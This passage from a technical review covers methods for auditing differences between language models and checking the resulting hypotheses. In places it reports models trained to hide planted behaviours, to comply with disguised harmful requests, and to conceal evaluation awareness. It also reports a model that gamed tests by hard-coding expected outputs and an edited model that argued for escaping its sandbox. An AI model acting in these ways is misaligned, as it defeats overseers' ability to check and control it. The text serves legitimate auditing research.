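The adapter in this test was trained on six of the eight categories, which the team chose because they gave the best overall performance. If the team considered the AuditBench results when choosing, 59% is probably a little too high.

A success on AuditBench also means less than it seems to, because only one of the ten predictions has to be right. If every successful run contained exactly one correct prediction, a success rate of 59% would mean that about 6% of all predictions were correct. The true share may be higher, since an agent can describe the same behaviour in several ways, and some predictions may describe real quirks of Llama that nobody planted, but the published score doesn't measure this. The benchmark's classifier is also given the answer and uses it to pick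 out the right prediction, whereas an auditor of a real model has no answer to compare the ten predictions with.

The agent's success also depended on how the models had been trained. Averaged over tools, it found 51.3% of behaviours in the easiest group, whose models had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It found 22.2% in the hardest group, whose models had learned from example conversations and had been trained more strongly not to admit the behaviour.

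Shenoy and colleagues also tested the adapter on malicious fine-tuning. They trained nine models to comply with harmful requests when the requests were disguised, and to behave normally otherwise. A summary of the adapter's reports included the real behaviour among its top five statements in 57.8% of attempts, although the adapter had never trained on anything similar. The reports described the models' willingness to comply, but here too they omitted the condition for the behaviour, since they never mentioned the disguise.

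### Asking questions about activations

Adapters of this kind make a model describe what it tends to do. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, instead train a separate describer to answer questions about another model's activations. An activation oracle is a copy of the original model with an adapter that lets it take activations as part of a question. One of their examples is a model that plays a guessing game and must never say its secret word, "tree". An auditor would proceed in three steps:

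1. Run the suspect model on a prompt and record its activations halfway through its layers.
2. Write a question for the oracle, with placeholder tokens where the activations should go.
3. Insert the activations at those placeholders and read the oracle's answer.

If $v$ is a recorded activation and $h$ is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, the insertion replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

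The formula gives every inserted activation the same length as $h$, so the oracle can take activations from different layers without further adjustment. It also discards the length of $v$. If $v$ is a difference between two models, the oracle receives the same input for a tiny difference as for a large one in the same direction, so an auditor has to measure the size separately.

The oracle is trained on about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about hidden instructions a model was following, such as what tone to adopt. Others are yes/no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. In the rest, the oracle predicts the words that came before or after the recorded activations. All the training activations come from the original model, but Karvonen and colleagues use the oracle on fine-tuned versions without training it further. Training took about 10 hours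 on one high-end processor for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 hours for Llama 3.3 70B.

On 20 models with secret words, the oracle named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internals. It also did better than the earlier methods on models trained to assume their user's gender, a change that Kempf and colleagues' pipelines and Google DeepMind's agent had missed in a similar Gemma model. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the team knew the secret and asked the oracle about it directly, which an auditor who didn't suspect an assumption about gender would have no reason to do.

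An oracle can also answer correctly without learning anything about the model. Activations contain a lot of information about the text that produced them, so an oracle may reconstruct the text and answer from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate. To rule it out, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, gave the models only a person's name, and asked the oracle for that person's favourite food or sport. The oracle was right about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The text didn't contain the facts, so some of the correct answers must have relied on information from the fine-tuned weights.

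But the fine-tuned open models answered the same kind of question correctly more than 80% of the time when asked directly. If a model isn't hiding anything, asking it can work better than reading its activations. The wording matters, though, because the same models did little better than chance on yes/no versions of the questions.

Oracles have more trouble with a property that varies from prompt to prompt. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5 27B to add a section sign to its answer when it recognised that someone was testing it, and not to mention this in its reasoning. The presence or absence of the sign gave them a label for each answer. They took activations from before the sign appeared and asked an oracle whether the model believed it was in an evaluation. Neither the oracle nor two other kinds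 of method consistently beat chance. An oracle still gives an answer in such cases, because its training doesn't teach it to express uncertainty.

On AuditBench, oracles were among the more useful tools that read a model's internals. In one set of runs on a model sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 14 of 16 with an oracle. But it found it in 15 of 16 with the best prompting tools, which need no access to internals.

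### Subtracting one model's activations from the other's

If both models read the same text, an auditor can subtract one model's activations from the other's. Much of what the text itself contributes cancels out, and what remains should reflect the fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this for 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference

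$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x_n) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x_n)\right),$$

where $h_j(x_n)$ is the activation in the middle layer at token $j$ of text $x_n$. If fine-tuning had no consistent effect on unrelated text, this average would be close to zero.

The team put the average difference into words in two ways. It found the tokens that the difference most resembled, which for a model trained on risky investment advice included "stocks", "investments" and "high". It also enlarged the difference and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model was writing, which made the output more like the fine-tuning data. For example, one model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. When the team altered its activations this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the reply included a cosy cat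 coffee.

A describer, GPT-5, received these activation results for 33 model organisms, could send five prompts to both models, and was then asked to state the purpose of the fine-tuning. It identified at least the general subject for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% when it had 50 prompts but no activation results. It gave a detailed and largely correct description for 30% with the activation results and 1% without them. With the activation results but no prompts, it identified the subject for 82%.

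These results are impressive, but they may apply more to model organisms than to real updates. The organisms had mostly trained on thousands of examples about one subject, and Minder and colleagues think the models had learned to keep that subject active all the time. To test this, they took the component of each fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference and swapped in the original model's component. All three models they tried got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of them got better at predicting ordinary text.

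Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. One ordinary text for every ten documents weakened it substantially, and with equal amounts the describer's average score fell to 2 out of 5 (the score for naming the subject) or lower. Broad training, such as turning a base model into a chat assistant, left little or no readable trace. The method therefore suits an auditor who suspects that someone has trained a model further on a single subject. It is unlikely to explain what changed in a developer's regular release, because the training for those combines many kinds of data.

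Karvonen and colleagues also gave their oracle activation differences. They tested it on six models whose training data was half ordinary chat and half bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. The oracle had not been trained on such differences, and they asked it only what was happening in the text. An agent that read the oracle's answers scored 2 out of 5 on average, the same as with Minder and colleagues' method and slightly better than without access to model internals. The oracle needed no model-specific tuning, while Minder and colleagues' method needed about 100 trial outputs to set how much to enlarge the difference.

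### Features that one model has and the other lacks

Averaging the activation differences over many texts can reveal one dominant change, but it mixes several changes together. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can separate them. One option is to train an SAE on the differences between the two models' activations, so that each feature represents something that changed. This SAE can't show whether the original model already had a weaker version of a feature, because subtracting one model's activations from the other's removes that information.

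A crosscoder avoids this by learning from both models' activations together. It reconstructs them as

$$\hat h_A = \sum_k f_k\, a_k, \qquad \hat h_B = \sum_k f_k\, b_k,$$

where $f_k$ is the strength of feature $k$ on the current token, and $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the directions that represent it in each model. If $a_k$ and $b_k$ have similar lengths, both models use the feature. If $a_k$ is close to zero, only Model B seems to have it. The two models don't need to be the same size, because each has its own directions. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* uses this to compare models that don't share an original, which none of the adapters or subtractions above can do.

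A feature that seems new in a fine-tuned model may already exist in the base model. Crosscoders are trained to keep most features inactive on any one token. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), also by Minder and Dumas's team, identifies two problems with the features that earlier work had attributed to fine-tuning.

A crosscoder can also miss a small change, because two related models compute mostly the same things and shared features take up most of its capacity. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves some features for what the models don't share and trains them on the activation differences. It found a relevant feature in all ten model organisms tested, compared with six for an earlier variant and five and four for two standard crosscoders. A feature counted only if it was active on relevant text and strengthening it changed the model's behaviour.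 The organisms were narrowly trained, like those Minder and colleagues studied, so even the simple average might have revealed many of these changes.

A feature is only a direction in a list of numbers until someone gives it a label. In *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues used a crosscoder to compare Gemma 2 9B, in its chat version, with a variant that had further training by a method called SimPO. The variant did better on LMArena, the later name of Chatbot Arena, and the team wanted to know whether it had become more capable or only more appealing to voters. It sorted the features that distinguished the models into categories and reported how each category had changed:

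| Category of features | Change in the SimPO variant |
|---|---|
| Instruction-following | +151.7% |
| Multilingual capabilities | +43.8% |
| Safety mechanisms | +32.8% |
| References to itself as a model | −44.1% |
| Hallucination management | −68.5% |

The percentages describe features grouped under labels, not the models' answers, so they don't establish that the variant makes up more facts (last row) or follows instructions two and a half times as well (first row). To test the first claim, an auditor would ask both models factual questions and check the answers. Boughorbel and colleagues set out to attribute differences in performance to changes inside the model instead of to surface measurements. The labels are a good source of hypotheses for that purpose, but each hypothesis still has to pass a test on the models' outputs.

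Feature labels can mislead. They usually describe the text on which a feature is active, which may be narrower than the behaviour the feature belongs to. For example, Kempf and colleagues found labels describing pipe and hyphen characters where an ordinary reader would see tables. On AuditBench, one model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned only the answers the tests expected. An SAE produced accurate and relevant labels about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent that read them asked the model some general coding questions and missed the cheating.

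## Testing a description before relying on it

A feature label or a sentence from a describer is only a hypothesis until someone tests it. An auditor has five kinds of check available, and it makes sense to start with those that take the least effort, because they rule out hypotheses that aren't worth testing with the more demanding ones.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
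| Support in the data the describer saw | The describer didn't misread its evidence | Whether the pattern appears in new outputs |
| Simulation test | The description helps a reader predict outputs or disagreements | Whether it gives the real reason for them |
| Discrimination test | The description helps a judge tell the models' outputs apart | Whether every part of it is true |
| Direct counting | How often a well-defined feature occurs in each model's outputs | Anything a program can't recognise, such as honesty |
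| Human reading | The outputs fit the description as people understand it | How common the difference is, unless people read many outputs |

### Support in the data the describer saw

One check is to have a judge apply each hypothesis to the outputs it came from. Kempf and colleagues use "acceptance rate" for the share of hypotheses that pass. Their judge sees the two answers to each prompt in random order and picks the one that fits the hypothesis better, without knowing which model the hypothesis names. If the judge mostly picks the other model's answers, the describer probably misread the evidence, and the auditor can drop the hypothesis without collecting new data.

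Passing this check is much weaker evidence than failing it. Suppose two identical models each answer 20 prompts, and a describer compares the answers on 100 unrelated traits. If chance alone determines which answer shows more of each trait, then for about four traits, one model will show more of the trait on at least 15 of the 20 prompts. All four would pass this check, so the later checks use held-out data.

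### Predicting with and without the description

A simulation test has to run twice, once without the description and once with it, to show what the description adds. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) does this for explanations of a single model's answers. A predictor first sees a question, the model's answer and a new question, and predicts the model's answer to the new question. It then predicts again with the explanation added. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also uses two phases, with both people and language models as predictors. The published tests of VERBA and SLED have no phase without the description, so their scores are hard to interpret.

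*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* turns the two accuracies into one number, the normalised simulatability gain:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If predictions are 80% accurate without an explanation and 85% accurate with one, the explanation eliminates 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%, of the errors. This share is the gain. Across 18 language models, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, for gains of 11–37%. An auditor could test a description of two models in the same way, by comparing how accurately the predictor forecasts whether the models will disagree on new inputs with and without the description.

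The choice of new inputs affects the result. If they differ from the original in only one respect, the test misses explanations that get combinations of features wrong. If they differ too much, the test measures general knowledge. For example, a model might explain that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs more grams. Predicting how the model will compare a pea with a dollar bill depends mostly on the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* avoids both problems by using real rows from a dataset that differ from the original in at most two features.

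An average gain can also hide explanations that make predictions worse. In about 6–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on into four men and swerving into four women. It drove on, and explained that it wouldn't take active measures when the numbers were equal. But when the men and women were swapped, it swerved. An auditor should therefore count the predictions that a description made worse, as well as measure the overall gain.

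### Predictors that ignore the description

As with VERBA's diabetes data, a predictor may score well by solving the original task itself. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* measured this with text classifiers, including one that sorts short biographies by profession. The classifier was wrong on half the test cases, so a predictor that always gave the correct answer would score 50%. Predictors that saw only the task and the category names scored above 70% on several datasets. They must therefore have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, perhaps because many of the mistakes were on ambiguous texts.

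Adding explanations barely changed most of these predictions, even when the explanations were very different. One method explained the category "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another showed only words that counted against it, such as "professor". Both methods scored 0.712 on a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons. Explanations helped more on the harder task of telling apart similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance.

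Hiding the category names behind labels such as "Class 1" stops the predictor from solving the task directly, but an explanation can then help just by revealing what the labels stand for. The team tested a fake explanation that did only this, and it beat every real method despite containing nothing about how the classifier makes decisions. A description of two language models could similarly help a judge by identifying the models. If it mentions that Model B is a reasoning model from DeepSeek, the judge might use prior knowledge of DeepSeek's models to recognise the outputs. An auditor should remove such clues and include plenty of disagreements in the test, as Malladi and colleagues did.

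The result also depends on the choice of predictor. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Explanations from the original models didn't help any of them. Explanations from models with further training helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones less accurate, because those explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Testing with only a weak predictor would have made the training look successful.

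### Frequency and accuracy

In a discrimination test, the judge gets the description and has to work out which model wrote an output. The outputs can come in pairs, as in the judge's comparisons for Kempf and colleagues. For a hypothesis $h$ and each of $n$ held-out prompts, let $J$ be 1 if the judge picks the model that the hypothesis names, −1 if it picks the other model, and 0 if it picks neither. Then

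$$\text{frequency}(h) = \frac{\text{number of prompts with } J \neq 0}{n},$$

$$\text{accuracy}(h) = \frac{\text{number of prompts with } J = 1}{\text{number of prompts with } J \neq 0}.$$

Earlier work, including that of Jiang and colleagues, combined the two by subtracting one model's rate from the other's. In the terms above, the combined score is

$$\text{difference}(h) = \text{frequency}(h) \times \big(2 \times \text{accuracy}(h) - 1\big).$$

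This score can be the same for two very different findings. Take 500 held-out prompts and these two hypotheses:

| | Frequency | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives dangerous medical advice | 4% | 20 | 0 | 100% | 4 points |
| Has a slightly warmer tone | 100% | 260 | 240 | 52% | 4 points |

The difference in medical advice is rare but almost certainly real, since 20 coin tosses all come up heads only about once in a million tries. The difference in tone may not exist, because 500 coin tosses give at least 260 heads about one time in five. An auditor who ranked hypotheses by the combined score would treat the two differences as equally important. Zhong and colleagues' validity measure has the same weakness, because it is also one share minus another.

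### Testing one answer at a time

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues build a discrimination test into a full pipeline that compares a model with a changed version of itself and tests each hypothesis on the kind of prompt that led to it.

1. The pipeline sorts prompts into groups by meaning, by clustering their embeddings or using categories that the dataset already has.
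2. Both models answer every prompt, so that each group contains paired answers. The pipeline then sets some prompts aside as held-out data.
3. GPT-5, the describer, sees 20 answers from each model in a group and writes one hypothesis of up to 100 words. Its instructions are to concentrate on content and meaning more than on style.
4. The judge, a version of Qwen3, reads the hypothesis and one held-out prompt with one answer. It doesn't know which model wrote the answer, and it gives a score from 0 (certainly Model 2) to 100 (certainly Model 1).
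5. The pipeline compares the judge's scores for the two models' answers and keeps the hypothesis if they differ by more than chance would explain.

The comparison uses the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen answer from Model 1 scores higher than a randomly chosen answer from Model 2, with ties counting as half. Suppose three answers from Model 1 score 90, 70 and 40, and three from Model 2 score 60, 30 and 20. Model 1's answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. An AUC of 0.5 means the hypothesis didn't help the judge at all, and 1 means every answer from Model 1 scored higher than every answer from Model 2.

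The Mann–Whitney test then turns the AUC into a p-value. The p-value depends heavily on $N$, the number of answers judged, because chance moves the AUC away from 0.5 by about $1/\sqrt{3N}$ in a typical test. An AUC of 0.60 has a p-value of about 0.03 with 120 answers, but about 0.0003 with 400. A large test can therefore produce a small p-value even when the difference is weak, so an auditor should report the AUC as well.

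Pope and colleagues also calculate each hypothesis's AUC on prompts from other groups. If a hypothesis separates the models well only on questions about religion, it may still be true, but the auditor should report it as a difference on those questions.

### Correcting for many hypotheses

When a pipeline tests many hypotheses, some will pass by chance. Pope and colleagues limit this with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep the false discovery rate at or below 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one at rank $i$ of $M$ a limit of $0.05 \times i/M$. For five hypotheses, the result might be:

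| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.05 | No |

The correction accepts every hypothesis up to and including the last one in the ranking whose p-value is within its limit. Three hypotheses pass here. Without a correction, four would pass, because 0.045 is below 0.05. The stricter Bonferroni correction gives every p-value the same limit of 0.05/5 = 0.01, so only two would pass.

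The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee doesn't cover every kind of dependence between test results. Madras and colleagues use scores instead of p-values partly because a correction based on their scores does. But in its basic form, with $\kappa = 0.5$, their rule would accept none of the five hypotheses after one batch of queries. A p-value of 0.001 becomes a score of about 16, and a hypothesis needs a score of 100 if no others pass. When they added a correction of this kind to methods in which a language model judged its own findings, the number of true discoveries fell by 36% on average. Without it, those methods had false discovery rates between about 40% and 100%.

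### Thirty-six planted personas

Pope and colleagues tested whether validated hypotheses describe the real difference between two models by introducing a known difference. They took two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and told one to answer as a person with a given trait. They ran the pipeline four times for each of 36 such personas, including a music lover, a Hindu and a supporter of gun rights. The prompts came in groups about the other 35 traits. For example, the model playing a Hindu might be asked whether it agreed with a statement about same-sex attraction.

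On average, 34.6 of the 35 groups produced a hypothesis that passed, but only about 65% of groups produced a hypothesis that named the planted persona. Every run had at least one hypothesis that named it.

| | AUC in its own group | AUC in other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis names the persona | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Hypothesis doesn't name the persona | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The hypotheses that missed the persona still separated the models well. Pope and colleagues found that these hypotheses usually described related but less specific traits. The way the team planted the personas probably helped too. They instructed the model to present the opinions as its own and not to mention that it was playing a role, whereas the original model often replied that it was an AI without personal opinions. A hypothesis stating only that Model 1 calls itself an AI and Model 2 speaks as a person could separate the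 models for almost any persona.

Passing the test therefore shows that a hypothesis helps to tell the models apart, but not that it names the change someone made or that each of its clauses is true. An auditor who picked a validated hypothesis at random would have roughly a one in three chance of getting one that misses the persona.

The share of groups that named the persona ranged from 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights to 88% for a wish to influence the world. Pope and colleagues think the model was reluctant to express some personas. Opposition to abortion appeared mainly on prompts about closely related subjects, so finding such a difference requires a varied prompt set.

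### Three real changes

Pope and colleagues then applied the pipeline to three models that other researchers' methods had changed:

- **Reasoning distillation:** Llama 3.1 8B after training on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.
- **Knowledge editing:** Llama 3 8B after direct changes to its weights that were meant to alter ten facts.
- **Unlearning:** Llama 2 7B after training to forget Harry Potter.

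They used three sets of prompts. Persona has statements in 135 categories, each of which the model can agree or disagree with. BOLD has the openings of Wikipedia sentences for the model to finish, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives averages over three runs, with the AUCs only for hypotheses that passed. (For distillation, the paper's text swaps the BOLD and TruthfulQA counts, but TruthfulQA had only 15 hypotheses.)

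| Change | Prompts | Hypotheses | Passed | AUC in own group | AUC in other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | Persona | 135 | 108 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| | BOLD | 50 | 25.3 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Knowledge editing | Persona | 135 | 41 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| | BOLD | 50 | 37.3 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Unlearning | Persona | 135 | 0 | – | – |
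| | BOLD | 50 | 10 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| | TruthfulQA | 15 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The judge read 120 answers per hypothesis for distillation, 200 for editing and 400 for unlearning. The unlearning test could therefore detect the smallest differences, yet it found the fewest, which strengthens the evidence that unlearning had the mildest effects on these prompts.

The distilled model stayed on the subject more, reasoned in steps and more often described itself as an AI without goals of its own. The original more often wandered into anecdotes and sometimes endorsed harmful statements. Pope and colleagues suggest that the effects of DeepSeek's training with human feedback carried over to the distilled model along with DeepSeek's reasoning. But the original was a base model, with no training as an assistant, so training it on almost any well-behaved assistant's answers might have had a similar effect.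 The discrimination test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

As a side effect of knowledge editing, the model often described actors as political figures from Albania or the Soviet Union when completing sentences about them. This hypothesis had an AUC of 0.88 in its own group but 0.56 in the others. One of the ten edits had made Tirana, the capital of Albania, the answer to a question about where someone lived, so that edit is a plausible cause. An auditor could test this by making ten edits unrelated to Albania and checking whether the side effect disappears.

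Pope and colleagues also report, on weaker evidence, that the edited model became more willing to justify harm or deception. For example, one hypothesis is that the edited model treats a sandbox (a restricted environment for running an AI system safely) as imprisonment and more often argues for escape. Its AUC was 0.58 in its own group and 0.49 elsewhere, so it could not distinguish the models outside questions about sandboxes. Still, a standard yes-or-no version of the Persona test would not have revealed most of these changes, since the edited model's probability of agreeing changed by only about 1.5 percentage points on average.

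The unlearned model more often left sentences unfinished or completed them with vague or wrong facts, even when the sentences had nothing to do with Harry Potter. The average AUC of 0.59 probably overstates this effect. The lowest AUC that passed was about 0.57, so a hypothesis with a true AUC of 0.55 could pass only by scoring higher than that by chance, and the table leaves out those that didn't pass. The AUC of 0.55 on other groups doesn't have this problem, because the pipeline didn't use it to select hypotheses.

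The pipeline cost about \$0.09 per hypothesis in fees for the describer and judge, or roughly \$18 for the 200 hypotheses about each change. The judge processed most of the text, so Pope and colleagues chose a cheap model for it. These fees don't include the cost of running the two models being compared.

### Long hypotheses and untested summaries

A describer allowed up to 100 words can put several differences into one hypothesis. According to one such hypothesis, the distilled model exposes its reasoning, defines terms, suggests concrete actions and introduces the idea of the "Chinese Dream". The hypothesis had an AUC of 0.90. A judge could probably achieve much of that score by looking for phrases such as "let me break this down", so the hypothesis would pass even if the claim about the Chinese Dream were wrong.

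Pope and colleagues shortened some hypotheses by hand and tested them again. Shortening the one about step-by-step analysis lowered its AUC to 0.75, so the removed details had helped the judge. Shortening a hypothesis about anti-LGBTQ arguments made little difference (0.73 before and 0.75 after). Testing each clause separately would also reveal any that describe the difference backwards, with an AUC below 0.5.

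The final summaries also need testing. GPT-5 groups the validated hypotheses into themes, such as "more often endorses deception", and these themes are what most readers will see. The pipeline tests the hypotheses but not the themes, which Pope and colleagues list as future work. Each theme is short enough for the judge to test as a hypothesis.

As with BehaviorBox's features, several of the hypotheses that pass can describe the same difference. To find duplicates, the pipeline has the judge score the same set of answers under every hypothesis. If two hypotheses give high scores to the same answers and low scores to the same answers, they probably describe the same difference, even if they are worded differently. The pipeline uses these scores to group the hypotheses into at most eight clusters and picks one strong hypothesis from each.

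### How far to trust the judge

All these figures depend on a language model's judgement, which can be inconsistent. Kempf and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify whether answers assumed that the user was a woman. Two packing guides for Morocco recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge classified only one of them as assuming a female user. On English prompts, it also disagreed with a newer judge, Gemini 3 Flash, about which of two models made the assumption more often.

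The effect of the judge's errors depends on whether they are equally common for both models. Suppose a trait appears in 10% of Model A's answers and 5% of Model B's. For both models, the judge detects the trait in 80% of the answers that have it and wrongly reports it in 10% of those that don't. It will then report the trait in 17% of A's answers and 13.5% of B's, so the real difference of 5 percentage points shrinks to 3.5. When error rates are equal like this, the errors mainly make an auditor miss differences.

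Now suppose the trait appears in 5% of both models' answers, but A writes longer answers, and the judge wrongly flags 15% of A's answers that lack the trait, compared with 10% of B's. The judge will report the trait in about 18% of A's answers and 13.5% of B's, a false difference of nearly 5 points. More data will only make this difference look more certain. Blinding the judge won't fix it either, since the judge can still see how long each answer is.

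An auditor can look for this by labelling a sample of answers from each model by hand and measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) shows how to build a judge's error rates into a statistical test of how often a single model fails. The test keeps its limit on false alarms even when the judge is imperfect. In simulations, the test was less likely to miss an effect when the judge caught more real failures or wrongly flagged fewer answers as failures.

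### Trying different judges

Pope and colleagues repeated their case studies with two other judges. The table gives the average number of hypotheses that passed per set of prompts.

| Judge | Reasoning distillation | Knowledge editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 52.7 | 29.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 53.3 | 14.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 44.7 | 16.7 | 0.7 |

All three judges ranked the changes in the same order, so the broad conclusion doesn't depend on which judge is used. But Qwen accepted about twice as many hypotheses about knowledge editing as the others did, so an auditor who used only one judge could easily have reported half or twice as many differences as an auditor who used another.

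The judges also disagreed about which hypotheses were best. Judging by the published overlaps for distillation and editing, Qwen and another judge shared only 14 or 15 of their top 27 hypotheses on Persona, but 8 of their top 10 on BOLD. These figures are only a rough guide, because the paper lists the same overlaps for Gemini as for GPT-5 nano in all six of these comparisons, which may be a copying error.

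A further risk arises if the describer and the judge are the same model or closely related. If both tend to rate long answers as thorough, the describer will report that Model A is more thorough and the judge will confirm it, although a person might find the answers merely long. Kempf and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles in their language-model pipeline, and two of the models they compared were also Gemini models. Pope and colleagues used GPT-5 as the describer and Qwen as the main judge. In their comparison of judges, GPT-5 nano, which would have been the most likely to favour GPT-5's hypotheses, accepted fewer than Qwen for all three changes. This is mildly reassuring, though GPT-5 nano is much weaker than GPT-5, and a weak judge may miss differences that a strong one would find.

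For important hypotheses, the auditor should therefore use at least two judges from different developers, none of them related to the describer. The judges should also assess these hypotheses one at a time. Kempf and colleagues gave their judge up to ten hypotheses at once to save money, so its answer about one could influence its answer about another.

### Counting directly

Programs can count words, tables, links, refusals that use a standard phrase, or answers in French. These counts can replace the judge's figures or show whether those figures are roughly right. In the Gemini comparison, a search found tables in 13.9% of the preview's answers, close to the judge's frequency of 11.4% for the hypothesis about tables.

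Counting with a program is useful for rare features because they require large samples. To detect reliably that one model does something in 2% of answers and another in 1%, an auditor needs about 2,300 answers from each. A program can search that many in seconds, while a judge would have to read them all.

The auditor still has to decide what to count. A search for the pipe character will find tables, but also some computer code. A feature's count per thousand words can give a different result from the share of answers that contain it, so both are worth calculating when the models' answers differ in length. Some hypotheses can't be reduced to a count. For example, a program can find the words "I'm not sure", but it can't determine whether the uncertainty was justified.

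### Having people read the outputs

Kempf and colleagues consider manual checks of high-impact hypotheses essential. The most useful kind is a small discrimination test. A person reads the hypothesis, then looks at 50 pairs of unlabeled, held-out answers and decides which answer in each pair fits it better. Someone who guessed would get 32 or more right only about 3% of the time. If a judge passes a hypothesis but careful readers can't do better than guessing, the judge and the readers probably apply its wording differently.

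People should also read the answers that most clearly support the hypothesis and those that most clearly contradict it. They may find that a pattern comes from one odd type of prompt, or that an answer described as dangerous is a joke the user asked for.

Readers disagree with each other too. When two of Pope's team independently judged whether each of 60 hypotheses named the planted persona, they agreed on 77%. The language model used for this in the experiment agreed with one of them on 83% and with the other on 77%. Corrected for chance, the two people's agreement was 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement. For a claim as loose as "this description matches that trait", a person's verdict isn't clearly better than a language model's, so an auditor should use more than one reader and report how often they agreed.

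## Descriptions of differences that are not there

Careful readers and a good judge catch many false statements, but it helps to know how they arise. A false statement may describe a difference that does not exist, or it may describe a real difference but get its extent or cause wrong. The table gives an example of each error.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented difference | An adapter trained on models that hide their abilities reports the same of a model that doesn't |
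| Random variation read as a pattern | Model A uses bullet points in four of five answers and Model B in one of five, but both use them half the time |
| Wrong condition or scope | "Model A indents Python by four spaces and Model B by two", when they differ only if the prompt mentions an animal |
| False clause or cause | "Model B has a more permissive safety filter", when the evidence is only that Model B sometimes complied |

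### Prompts and expectations that invite an answer

A language model that has to name a difference between two models will name one even if there is none. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope and colleagues tell GPT-5 that two sets of texts come from different models and instruct it to describe how their content differs, without offering the option of reporting no difference. If the models behave alike on the prompts used to produce the texts, GPT-5 will still write a hypothesis, and only the later test can reject it.

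Google DeepMind tells its agent that reporting no difference is a valid outcome, but an agent may then report none when a difference is real but subtle. Google DeepMind also asks the agent for novel or surprising differences, which could lead it to favour a striking pattern over a dull but better supported one. Kempf and colleagues score hypotheses separately for interest and accuracy, so a reader can see when an interesting hypothesis is poorly supported.

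Asking for variety can also make more hypotheses fail. Pope and colleagues' pipeline prompts GPT-5 to look for differences that earlier hypotheses haven't covered. The team ran the pipeline with and without this instruction on the Persona prompts, which give 135 hypotheses per run. For the model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, an average of 114 hypotheses passed with the instruction and 126 without it. For the model with edited facts, the averages were 15 and 24. Some of the hypotheses that failed may describe real differences too weak to detect. Pope and colleagues keep the instruction because without it GPT-5 more often repeats the most obvious differences.

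A describer can also invent a difference from its general knowledge. VERBA's describer is given a table's column names, and names such as "age" and "glucose" suggest a medical explanation whatever the classifiers do. It might write that Model 2 relies more on glucose in older patients, even if the models differ only by random noise. To test for this, an auditor can swap the name "glucose" with another column's name, without moving the data, and run the describer again. If it still names glucose, its description is based on the column name rather than the data.

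The remedy is to call the columns "feature 1", "feature 2" and so on, then restore the names in the finished description. But general knowledge also helps a describer find the right feature among many, so the describer may miss some real differences when the names are hidden. An auditor can run the describer with and without the names and test the hypotheses from both runs on held-out data.

### Random variation read as a pattern

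Suppose two copies of one model both use bullet points in half their answers, and an agent collects five answers from each. The number of answers with bullet points will differ by three or more about 11% of the time, for example four from one copy and one from the other.

A result of five against none is much stronger evidence, since it happens by chance only about once in 500 comparisons. But if an auditor runs the agent 50 times and it looks at 20 unrelated traits each time, about two of those 1,000 comparisons will show this result by chance.

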